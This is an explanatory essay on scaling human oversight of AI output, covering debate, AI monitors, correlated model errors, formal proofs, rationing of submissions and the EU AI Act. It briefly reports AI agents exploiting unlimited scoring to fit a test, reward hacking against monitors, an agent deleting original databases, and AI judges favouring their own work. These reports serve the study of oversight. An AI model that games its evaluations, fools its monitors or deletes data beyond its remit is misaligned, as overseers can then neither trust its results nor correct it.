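In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the weaker model's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80 percent when the training also encouraged confident predictions, even those that contradicted the weaker model's labels. The results were much worse for predicting which chat answers people prefer, the task of a reward model.

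By 2026, AI agents could improve on such methods themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents try to raise the PGR on a set of chat preferences, with a tiny model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. Two researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning older methods. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. They could submit unlimited attempts for scoring and found ways to exploit this, so part of the gain may have come from fitting the test.

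A fixed set of human labels would be enough to train such a student, however many outputs it later produces, so weak-to-strong training could in principle address both gaps. But it gives people no new way to tell whether it has worked. Wen and colleagues could calculate the PGR because they had the correct answers. People supervising a system that knows more than they do would have to decide, whenever it disagreed with them, whether it had avoided their mistakes or made new ones.

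### Do a few judgments carry over to many outputs?

Critiques and debates mainly reduce the effort a person needs to judge a hard question. A judge who needs five minutes for a debate instead of four hours for a full review can handle 48 times as many items in the same time. But if people judge every debate, their workload still grows with the number of outputs.

Irving and colleagues foresaw this and proposed that people judge only some debates. A reward model trained to predict their verdicts would score the rest. After training, the system could answer without holding a debate. The method helps with the volume of output only if the reward model predicts verdicts accurately for debates that people don't see, and if the system still behaves well when nobody debates its outputs.

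There is decent evidence that debate training carries over to similar problems. Kenton and colleagues found that the debate-trained model kept its advantage in accuracy on problems it hadn't trained on. They had split one collection of mathematics problems at random, so the new problems were of the same kind as the training problems. The judge was an AI model throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how far training on people's verdicts would carry over.

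Evidence about new kinds of output is patchier. McAleese and colleagues' critics, which had been trained on code, found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", even though most of the tasks were unrelated to code. This is a striking success, but the count doesn't measure how many errors the critics missed. Wen and colleagues tried two of their agents' methods on other subjects. Both worked for mathematics, but only one worked for code. When they tried one of the best ideas on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

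Carro and colleagues tested whether reading a debate about one aspect of a topic helps people answer a question about another aspect. Accuracy was 50.6 percent before people read the debate and 58.4 percent after. Carro and colleagues say the benefit transferred, but by their own statistical test the difference could easily be due to chance. So a judge may need a new debate for each question, even within one subject.

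Nearly all of these experiments use questions with known answers, because researchers otherwise couldn't score them. Scalable oversight is meant for questions whose answers nobody involved knows, and success on known questions may not carry over to those. In a partial test called sandwiching, non-experts judge with AI help, and researchers compare their verdicts with those of experts. A company could similarly take a small random sample of the encryption schemes its trained system has approved and pay cryptographers to spend weeks checking each one. The sample wouldn't have to grow with the system's output, but the company could test only work that some expert can still judge.

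## Checking AI output with machines

Scalable oversight still needs people to judge some outputs, or at least some debates about them. A company can instead have machines do nearly all the checking and show people only the flagged cases. People then see a tiny part of the output, and oversight of the rest depends on how well the machines flag the cases that need human review.

### From OLIVER to the spam filter

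Toffler's OLIVER, a personal computer that would gradually take over its owner's decisions, was an early version of this idea. The name stood for On-Line Interactive Vicarious Expediter and Responder, and honored the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge, who came up with the concept. OLIVERs might attend meetings with each other in their owners' place. One enthusiast Toffler quoted expected an OLIVER to copy its owner's vices too, so that a rude owner would get a rude machine. This would be a serious defect in a checker, because a machine that copied a careless reviewer would also approve work carelessly.

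Heylighen expected much less of machines. In the 2002 companion paper, he argued that computers are good at sorting through billions of items by fixed rules, but that keyword search could never solve information overload. It misses relevant documents that use different words, and it returns irrelevant ones that use the same word in another sense, such as "kind" meaning "type" when the user wanted "friendly". He thought judging relevance takes a huge amount of real-world experience, so a human had to make the final judgment.

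One of his own examples soon became a test of this view. He calculated that if 100 million people each spend one second deleting an unwanted email, they lose about 700 working weeks. In August 2002, four months after Heylighen dated his draft, the programmer Paul Graham described a filter that needed no list of forbidden words. It counted how often each word appeared in his spam and in his ordinary mail, and worked out how strongly each word pointed to spam. It then combined the most telling words in each new message. For two words that point to spam with probabilities *a* and *b*, the formula is

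P(spam) = *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

If both probabilities are 90 percent, the message is spam with a probability of 98.8 percent. Graham reported in January 2003 that his filter caught 99.5 percent of spam and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.03 percent of ordinary messages. In 2015, Google reported that spam made up less than 0.1 percent of the mail in an average Gmail inbox, and that under 0.05 percent of wanted mail ended up in the spam folder. Graham and Google each measured their own filters, but most people with an email account have seen similar results.

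A machine could identify spam without any experience of the world because spam has a distinctive vocabulary and people had already labeled plenty of examples. Heylighen was asking for something harder than removing junk, which was to decide which of the fifty remaining messages matters most. His broader argument has still aged badly, because AI models can now follow the meaning of a text well enough to judge relevance themselves.

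Checking AI output by machine is harder than filtering spam. Anyone can recognize spam at a glance and correct the filter with a click, but the programmer can't correct an AI checker this way because he can't tell which encryption schemes are safe. Mistakes also do more harm, since a missed security flaw can compromise a company's customer data, while a missed spam message wastes about a second of its reader's time.

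The biggest difference is that spam is common. Suppose half of a million messages are spam. A filter with Graham's error rates catches 497,500 of them and wrongly flags about 150 others, so nearly everything in the spam folder belongs there. Now suppose a filter with the same error rates checks a million AI outputs, of which ten are bad. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 300 good ones, so about 97 percent of its alarms are false.

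### What AI code reviewers catch

Automated tests catch only the failures that somebody anticipated, but an AI reviewer reads the code change itself and may notice others.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured how often AI reviewers catch known bugs. They collected 1,000 past changes from 98 public projects, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. Each AI reviewer received the software as it stood at the time, without being told there was a bug, and ranked its comments by severity. It passed if the known bug was among the first five.

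The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9 percent of the bugs. A model from five months earlier had caught 47.7 percent. The best reviewer caught 79.6 percent of the bugs that people had found before the change was merged and 64.2 percent of those found only afterwards. The second figure is more impressive because any review those changes originally got had missed the bug.

Performance dropped by up to 25.5 percent on 800 changes from one large company's private code, partly because more of these bugs could be recognized only by someone who knew the rest of the project. The models may also have seen some of the public code, and perhaps its later fixes, during training. AI reviewers also did worse on large, mixed changes, which take people the longest to review. The AI reviewers seldom ran the code, and some accepted misleading descriptions of what a change did.

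Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, so the study isn't fully independent. But they conclude that the machines still miss too much to work without people.

The benchmark leaves out false alarms, which can add a lot to the human workload. If a reviewer makes five comments and one identifies the known bug, the other four could be real problems, trivial complaints or mistakes. Suppose the six programmers from the earlier example get five AI comments on each of 60 changes a day. At two minutes per comment, they spend ten of their twelve hours of review time on the comments.

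Evidence on automated code review is mixed. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor issues but didn't increase the number of serious issues they found or save them time. They also cite a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company, where developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that others were wrong or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close.

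AI and human reviewers may also look for different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews of 179 pull requests with 447 improvements that people had suggested. ChatGPT suggested only 10 percent of those improvements, along with many that no person had mentioned. That 10 percent is much lower than Yang and colleagues' figures, probably in part because many human comments are about style and readability, on which even competent reviewers disagree. If ChatGPT's extra suggestions were good, using both kinds of reviewer would catch more than using either alone, but if they were mostly trivial, they would just give people more to read.

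### A thousand alarms a day

An AI monitor is a model that watches the outputs or actions of other AI systems and passes suspicious ones to a person. Suppose a company produces *V* outputs a day, of which a share *p* are bad. If the monitor catches a share *d* of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the good ones, the number of alarms is

*Vpd* + *V*(1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose ten of a million daily outputs are bad, and a monitor catches 90 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It raises nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, 1,009 alarms take about 168 hours, which is a full day's work for 21 people on eight-hour shifts. The next table varies only the false alarm rate.

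| Good outputs wrongly flagged | Alarms per day | Share that are real | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,009 | 0.1% | 209 |
| 0.1% | 1,009 | 0.9% | 21 |
| 0.01% | 109 | 8% | 2.3 |
| 0.001% | 19 | 47% | 0.4 |

With the monitor, the work takes 21 full-time reviewers. Reading everything at the same speed would take almost 21,000, so the monitor cuts the work by a factor of about 1,000. The work still grows, because alarms increase in proportion to output. The reviewers' workload would return to its level before the monitor in about 26 years if output grows by 30 percent a year, or in about five years if output doubles every six months.

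The 21 reviewers also face the problem of rare targets, since fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. In Wolfe's experiment, people missed 30 percent of targets when targets were about that rare. If these reviewers did the same, they would recognize about six of the nine real alarms each day. Including the one that the monitor missed, nearly four of the ten bad outputs would get through.

A company can reduce false alarms by making the monitor flag only the most suspicious outputs, but it usually misses more of the bad ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how reviewers would otherwise handle the alarms. If they have time for only 100 of the 1,009 alarms and choose them at random, they will find about one bad output. A stricter monitor that raises 100 alarms, five of them real, would be an improvement even though it catches only half of the bad outputs.

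### When most alarms are real

Even a monitor with very few false alarms can flag more problems than people can handle. In the closest large example, Anthropic (2026) uses Claude models to search existing open-source software, rather than new AI output, for security vulnerabilities. It pays outside security firms to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the software's maintainers.

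*Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the figures for May, and the table compares them with Anthropic's figures for November.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real, of those reviewed | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Not reviewed by outside firms | 21,119 | 31,590 |
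| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

The May figures cover only one model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, they show that a backlog can grow even as review improves. The firms more than tripled the number of findings they had reviewed, and the reviewed share rose from 8 to 17 percent, but the number of unreviewed findings rose by about 10,000. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and hasn't yet reported some of the flaws it has confirmed because it lacks the capacity.

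False alarms can't explain this backlog if the confirmation rate is typical, but it may not be. According to Help Net Security, the software security company Echo warns that the firms probably didn't get a random selection of the findings. Somebody may also have already reported a confirmed flaw, or the maintainers may not intend to fix it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many findings the company had reported duplicated its other findings, so it removed them from its totals.

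The problem is mainly that people can't process AI output as fast as it arrives, and this happens at more than one stage. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 629. About 3,200 of these reports went to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first, sometimes at the maintainers' request. This saves the firms time, but the maintainers then have to sort out any mistakes. AI could also write the fixes, but the maintainers would then have more code to review.

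Reviewers can sensibly start such a queue with the most dangerous flaws, but this requires reliable severity ratings. Echo compared Claude's ratings with later assessments for 27 published flaws. Fourteen ratings were wrong, and 13 of these were too high. Claude had called eight flaws critical, but only one kept that rating. An attacker could exploit one flaw only from inside the system with a privileged password, and the maintainers rated it low. The sample is small and unusual, but it suggests that reviewers who worked down Claude's list would sometimes be working on the wrong flaws.

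### Who checks the checker?

If people don't trust an AI system without a check, it isn't obvious why they should trust an AI monitor to check it. A second monitor could check the first, but then a third would have to check the second. Somebody has to end this regress, and if people do so by rechecking everything, the monitor has saved them no work.

The best reply is that people can test a checker once and then use it many times without repeating each of its judgments, just as a laboratory can calibrate a scale with known weights and then trust it with unknown ones. Suppose a company plants 300 known bad outputs among normal ones and the checker catches 270. Its estimated detection rate is 90 percent, plus or minus about 3.4 percentage points. The test takes the same amount of work whether the checker goes on to check a million outputs or a billion. Measuring false alarms is even easier,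 since people examine the alarms anyway.

Yang and colleagues used this method to determine whether each AI review had identified the known bug, because there were far too many reviews to read. They had three AI models vote and checked the result against their own verdicts on 40 reviews. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If about half of the 40 reviews had found the bug, the models and the researchers agreed on about 38 of them. The true agreement rate could then be anywhere from about 83 to 99 percent. This estimate is precise enough for comparing AI reviewers, but far too imprecise for a monitor that has to limit false alarms to one in a thousand.

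Their benchmark also suggests how people can test a checker on problems they couldn't have solved themselves. A programmer may be unable to spot a subtle bug in a code change from 2023, but she knows it's there because it later crashed the software. A company could likewise test a monitor on old encryption schemes that experts have since broken. Hindsight helps with the competence gap, but only for kinds of flaws that somebody eventually found.

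Such a test can go out of date, because a monitor that caught 90 percent of one model's mistakes may catch fewer of its successor's. The company therefore needs a new test for each new model. The test becomes almost worthless if developers train the AI system to satisfy the monitor, because that invites reward hacking, in which the system learns to satisfy the monitor without making fewer mistakes. Spammers similarly changed their wording to get past filters. People can keep up with the testing only if the systems change much less often than people can test them.

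### Do models make the same mistakes?

A second monitor helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of bad outputs, and a person looks at anything either one flags. If the monitors' mistakes are independent, 1 percent of bad outputs get past both. If the second misses 60 percent of what the first missed, 6 percent get past both.

The second monitor can instead recheck the first one's alarms. In the earlier example, suppose it keeps 90 percent of the real alarms and 1 percent of the false ones. The 1,009 alarms shrink to about 18, which one person can handle in three hours, although the two monitors together miss about two bad outputs a day instead of one. But if the features that misled the first monitor also lead the second to confirm half of the false alarms, more than 500 alarms remain.

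Evidence suggests that models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one collection of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random from the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33 percent of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the more accurate models also shared many errors with accurate models from other companies. Some of this overlap is to be expected, since the questions that good models still get wrong may have one especially plausible wrong answer. Even so, a second monitor from a different company may repeat the first one's mistakes.

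Models can also favor their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng, found that models rating summaries of news articles tended to score their own higher than people's judgments justified. The better a model was at recognizing its own writing, the stronger this bias was. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, found that AI judges also gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. These studies used models that are now old, so the size of the bias may have changed. There is still reason for concern, because a judge is less likely to notice a mistake it would have made itself.

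To reduce this bias, Yang and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as judges. The three agreed with one another slightly more than their joint verdict agreed with the researchers. The difference is too small to prove that the models shared errors, but it shows why agreement among models is a poor substitute for checking them against people or known answers.

A company can make its checks more independent by combining different kinds. A test that runs AI-written code and a model that reads the code are less likely to fail for the same reason than two models that read it.

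### Proofs that nobody has to read

Formal proof goes furthest toward ending the regress. A formal proof is an argument written so precisely that a computer can check every step. In proof languages such as Lean and Rocq, a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Experts can study the kernel thoroughly once, and then anyone can use it to check any number of proofs of any length.

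It therefore doesn't matter much who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that an AI model can produce nonsense without doing any harm, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. An AI judge, by contrast, may accept an argument that is persuasive but wrong.

Machine checking can save a lot of reading in mathematics. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long, and experts needed months to verify it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete version in Lean in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and proves 29,500 intermediate theorems. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to finish it. But the theorem itself fits in one sentence: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is a whole number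 greater than 2. A person who wants to know whether it is true has to check that the Lean statement means the same thing, but Lean's kernel can check the 13 million lines.

The same approach works for software, where the theorem is a claim about how a program behaves. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), these proofs used to take years of expert effort, which made them impractical for most programs. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that programs use).

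EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about libraries that Google already tested by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. For 239 of the fuzzing test programs, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so testing could never cover them all. The work took a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

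Smith (2026) puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles (2026) puts it at a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Even the lower figure would take someone about 25 years of full-time work to read at one line a second. The length hardly matters for oversight, since nobody needs to read the proofs.

All 239 proofs also establish essentially the same property, that a program doesn't crash. People had to define this only once and could then apply the definition to each program. For properties this general, machines can do nearly all of the additional work as output grows. But many important properties apply to just one program, such as the rule that only a manager can approve a refund above a certain amount. Somebody has to state and check each of these separately, so that work still grows with the number of programs.

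### Choosing what to prove

A correct proof of the wrong property can be worse than no proof, because people will trust the program more than they should. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts a list of customers by name, and the AI proves that its output is always in alphabetical order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this property. The programmer also needed to require that the output contain the same customers as the input. The kernel can't detect the omission because the proof is valid.

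The proofs about the 123 libraries cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of chip and with a simplified model of the Linux operating system. If the model is wrong, a real program might still crash. The proofs also don't rule out other kinds of bugs, so a library could leak a password without crashing.

Keles argues that proofs need no outside review, but that definitions, models and proof checkers do. He wants people to state which properties of a piece of software have been proved instead of calling it "formally verified". Verified software used to be published so rarely that other researchers could examine each case closely, and even then they found bugs. Keles guesses that AI may have increased the amount of such software a thousandfold. If he is even roughly right, the people who used to examine these definitions now face a throughput gap too.

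In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) likewise say that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications, which state precisely what a program should do. They work for a company that sells help with writing specifications, but another company's experience supports them. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how a mistake in the trusted base, the part that people accept without proof, made one theorem weaker than intended, though Claude proved the stronger version anyway. Succinct found most of its problems only after building a tool that helped people inspect the work.

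Writing a specification can require just as much expertise as reviewing the output. The programmer could ask for a proof that the encryption scheme decrypts every message correctly, and a machine could check it in seconds. But that proof wouldn't show whether an attacker can break the scheme, which is a different property that she doesn't know how to state. A cryptographer could state it, usually as a claim that breaking the scheme is at least as hard as solving some mathematical problem. With a proof of that claim, thousands of people could use the scheme without repeating the cryptographer's analysis, though they would still be relying on her judgment that the problem is hard enough.

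For some work, nobody can write a useful specification. Keles gives the example of a user interface, which depends partly on taste. It is similarly hard to write a theorem about whether an acne cream is too strong for a particular patient or whether an invention is obvious. People or AI judges will have to keep checking work like this by less certain methods.

### Proved but not understood

A person can know that a theorem is true without understanding why. In September, Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major open problems, but argued that solutions are only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. Mathematicians normally reach that understanding slowly, by discussing and simplifying a proof until students can learn it from a textbook.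 The signatories fear that AI companies will produce true statements too fast for this to happen.

In a reply included in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematical understanding has always changed along with its tools. He points to the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, too long for any one mathematician to absorb fully. People understood it collectively, and he expects them to do the same with AI proofs.

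Nguyen is right that no single person needs to understand everything. But the classification took decades, so many people had time to learn parts of it as it grew, while AI systems can now produce long proofs in days. Faster proof checking can't relieve the overload the signatories describe, because it comes from the time people need to learn from proofs that a computer has already accepted.

This is a problem for oversight only when a decision depends on understanding. The programmer can safely use a library that has been proved not to crash without ever reading the proof. But if the library will handle customers' passwords, she has to know enough about it to see that not crashing isn't the property she needs most.

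## Limiting what reaches the reviewer

An institution can let in less work for review, or let it in more slowly, instead of increasing its review capacity through hiring, debate or AI monitors.

### Screening, fees and delays

Toffler called for "a machinery for screening machines." Before a major technology came into wide use, companies and public agencies would examine its physical side effects, its effects on society and people's values, and whether it would speed up further change. If the likely harm was serious, an agency could seek a court order to delay the technology. He wanted to leave research free and control only how inventions spread.

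Such a screen judges a technology once, before millions of people use it, so heavier use creates no extra work for the reviewers. But Toffler's panels of psychologists, economists and other experts would have had to predict a technology's effects on society. He noted that people credit the car with reshaping cities and changing sexual customs. A panel in 1900 could have had years to study the car and still lacked the competence to foresee either effect. He also suggested trying new technologies in small areas first, which would replace some of the guessing with observation.

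Heylighen proposed charging senders for attention. They would pay each recipient about ten cents per message, and recipients could waive the fee for messages they liked. Sending an advertisement to 100 million people costs almost nothing, although the recipients together lose about 700 working weeks deleting it. With the fee, that mailing would cost up to $10 million, while a letter to a friend would usually cost nothing.

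Ten cents for one second of attention is $360 an hour, which would deter nearly any spammer. Ten cents for half an hour of code review is only 20 cents an hour, so a fee that protects reviewers has to rise with the time a submission takes. The waiver may be the more useful idea. Suppose an open-source project charged $50 for each security report and returned the money if the bug was real. Someone who sent a hundred invented reports would lose $5,000, while a careful researcher would lose very little. Volunteers would still have to read every report, but they would probably get far fewer.

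A delay gives people more time without reducing the number of items. Heylighen compares the trading delays that investigators recommended after the 1987 crash to the economist James Tobin's proposed tax on currency trades. American exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts in 1988. Under today's rules, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 normally stops trading for 15 minutes. That is long enough for traders to ask whether anything has happened to the companies, but the pause won't help a trader who has no idea what the shares are worth.

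### How Flow-by-Flow works

Naito's Flow-by-Flow is a more detailed plan for institutions such as patent offices. He wants to ration review without anyone screening submissions first. Screening by people would use up the time he is trying to protect, and if an AI system did it, somebody would have to check the system.

The plan starts with a score that estimates the work a submission will cause, using only features that a computer can count:

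*S* = max(1, *x*₁)^*w*₁ × max(1, *x*₂)^*w*₂ × …

Each *x* is the submission's count for one feature divided by the median count in its field, and each *w* is a weight. Suppose a patent application has 40 claims where the median is 20, 90 pages where the median is 30, and 10 references where the median is 20. With all weights equal to one, its score is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. The short reference list doesn't lower the score, because every below-median feature counts as one. Otherwise applicants could offset a very large number of claims by citing very few references.

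Multiplying makes sense if an examiner compares every claim with every reference, since twice as many of both means four times as many comparisons. But nobody has tested the score against real review times. Naito suggests that institutions test it on their own records, and add the features instead of multiplying them if that fits better. He would also take the medians from before AI writing tools spread. If the medians kept rising with current submissions, very long applications would soon count as normal.

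The institution also caps the total time reviewers spend, for example at 100 hours a week. Reviewers take submissions in order, review each one properly, and carry over whatever they don't finish. The institution sets the cap below the workload at which error rates start to rise, and occasionally plants known errors to see whether reviewers still catch them.

Submissions that score above a threshold take a slower path, as do those from people who have used up their allowance. In Naito's illustration, the applicant shows identification at an office, waits there, and receives a code that admits one submission to the queue. The wait is a base time multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold. With a base time of two hours and a threshold of 2, the application that scored 6 would mean a six-hour wait.

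Naito imagines requiring a person to spend two hours in a waiting room for each application, so that every extra submission takes human time. An AI system could write 100,000 applications overnight, but people would have to wait a total of 200,000 hours to submit them, or about 100 years of full-time work. Naito prefers time to money because a fee high enough to restrain a rich company would exclude many other applicants. He uses the waiting room to show that a submission process can slow submissions without judging their content or taking up reviewers' time. He doesn't recommend actually using one, which would be especially hard on people who are disabled, poor or far from an office.

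A rich company can still hire people to wait. If an application is worth $10,000 and waiting costs $30 an hour, the company gives up only when the wait exceeds 333 hours. The method therefore works best against large numbers of submissions that are each worth little.

### Why a cap needs a limit on admission

A cap guarantees that reviewers never work beyond a set number of hours, so they can keep reviewing at full depth. It doesn't guarantee that they ever catch up. If *Q* is the backlog in hours of work, *A* the work admitted each week and *K* the cap, the backlog a week later is

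max(0, *Q* + *A* − *K*)

If 120 hours of review work arrive each week and reviewers work at most 100, the backlog grows by 20 hours a week. After a year it is 1,040 hours, or more than ten weeks of work. To stop this growth, the institution has to limit incoming work to an average of no more than 100 hours a week.

Limiting what reaches the reviewer gets harder every year if demand keeps growing. If demand starts at 100 hours and grows by 30 percent a year, it reaches nearly 1,400 hours after ten years, and the institution can admit only about 7 percent of it. Naito concedes that when waiting times would become unreasonable, the institution must use quotas or a lottery, or accept a growing queue.

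A queue has an advantage over skimming because everyone can see the problem. Applicants can see how long the queue is and complain, and a government can decide whether to pay for more examiners.

### How much time it buys

In Naito's simulations, the whole plan delayed the median date at which an institution exceeds its capacity from year five to year eight. The table gives the median gain from adding the score and a limit on submissions, compared with relying on hiring and training.

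| Assumption | Median gain |
|---|---|
| Main simulation | 3 years |
| Score cuts the load by 95% at first and takes 50 years to lose its effect | 6 years |
| Score cuts the load by 50% at first and loses its effect in five years | none |
| Score without a limit on the number of submissions | 1 year |
| Limit on the number of submissions without a score | −1 year |
| Time per submission never grows | at least 16 years |

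If applicants learn to get around the score within about six years, the plan outlasts hiring alone in fewer than half of the runs, however well the score worked at first. Naito suspects they might need only one or two years, because AI systems are good at following instructions such as cutting a text to 15 pages without losing anything important. The plan loses a year in the fifth row because he assumes that running it takes money away from hiring. A limit that takes no money from hiring never does worse than hiring alone.

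The three-year gain may be optimistic for another reason. The main simulation assumes that a limit on each person keeps total submissions below twice their starting level, but such a limit can't do that if new people keep arriving. In that case the gain should be closer to the one year expected without a limit, and early evidence from preprint servers points that way.

### Limits already in force

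arXiv, the largest preprint server, doesn't conduct peer review, but volunteer moderators check papers before they appear. It has introduced several restrictions since 2025. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review elsewhere. This saves the moderators work, but partly by relying on journals and conferences whose reviewers are also busy.

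In May 2026, arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as invented references. A ban can discourage people from doing this without anyone having to read more papers, if they expect to be caught. CERN Courier (2026) quotes arXiv's scientific director as requiring "incontrovertible evidence", which people who cheat carefully are unlikely to leave. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it may be impossible to enforce at scale.

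Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that the time it took to write a paper used to limit the number of submissions, and calls the new rule a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation. The server received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier. These led to almost 9,000 support requests, about one for every four or five papers.

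In October, the first month with the limit, submissions rose to a record 42,152 (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). This was about 4 percent more than in September. Doubling in two years takes growth of about 3 percent a month, so there is no sign of a slowdown yet. One month is too short to show whether the limit works, and the total might have been higher without it. But the limit doesn't affect anyone who submits one or two papers a month, and 21,076 people submitting two each could produce the October total.

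SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, instead restricted submissions on one subject. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that it turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, to relieve its moderators and give them time to write a policy. Price (2026) quotes SocArXiv as happy to turn away work that would fit better elsewhere, such as on aiXiv, a server that accepts papers written by language models. This helps SocArXiv's moderators, but other readers or moderators still have to deal with the papers.

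The organizers of STOC 2027, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, limit each author to five papers and require a video of an author explaining each one. The video adds some human effort to every submission, much as the waiting room would. It also makes it harder to submit an AI-written proof that no author understands, although a reviewer has to watch the video to notice. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as either of the two previous conferences received. The limit didn't prevent the increase, though it may have made it smaller.

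The curl project, whose volunteers had struggled with false security reports, stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026. This makes false reports less profitable without making them more expensive to send. It also ends rewards for researchers who find real bugs, so a project that depends on outsiders to find security flaws may lose more than it gains.

### Giving AI agents less to ask about

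A company that runs its own AI agents has more options than a preprint server, because it decides what the agents can do. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the severity of AI risks depends on a system's autonomy and outside access as well as its capability. A company can restrict autonomy and access without using a less capable model.

The agent in the earlier example made a faulty copy of a customer database and then deleted the originals. If it had permission only to read the old database and write to the new one, it couldn't have deleted the originals, and nobody would have had to watch for that mistake. If the job requires deletion, the system can hide the old records for 30 days before erasing them, so that anyone who notices a problem can restore them. The programmer then has to approve only the final erasure, after a month to find out whether the copy works.

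Reserving approval for irreversible steps saves reviewers a lot of time, but their work still grows with the number of agents. Suppose 1,200 agents each make 100 permission requests a day. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible. At that rate, 960 of the requests would still need a person's approval. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 80 hours a day, or ten full-time reviewers. To keep that number from growing, the company running the agents has to make more actions reversible or run fewer agents.

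Somebody also has to decide which steps are important enough to require approval. If the agent decides, it may skip approval for the very action it has misunderstood. A fixed list of actions, such as sending money or erasing backups, avoids this problem but misses actions that are harmless alone but dangerous together. In the earlier example, one agent removed a login page and another put the tool on the internet. A rule that keeps any tool without a login page off the internet would have stopped this, whichever agent acted last and even if no reviewer noticed the connection.

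Restrictions can also deal with a competence gap by keeping out work that nobody can judge. The programmer can't tell whether a new encryption scheme is safe, but she can forbid her agents to invent one and require a standard library that cryptographers have studied for years. She may miss out on a better scheme, but that is a small loss for most companies.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it.

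Those duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Article 14 doesn't set a maximum workload or a minimum time per decision. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This directly addresses the competence gap, but it covers the throughput gap only if "support" includes enough time. A lawyer could argue that someone with two seconds per decision isn't overseeing effectively. But until a regulator or court says how much time is enough, a company can easily convince itself that it complies. Naito similarly criticizes oversight rules for specifying what reviewers must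 do but not how their capacity is to keep up with the volume of output.

The Act requires more checking when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This may catch more mistakes, but it also doubles the number of human checks.

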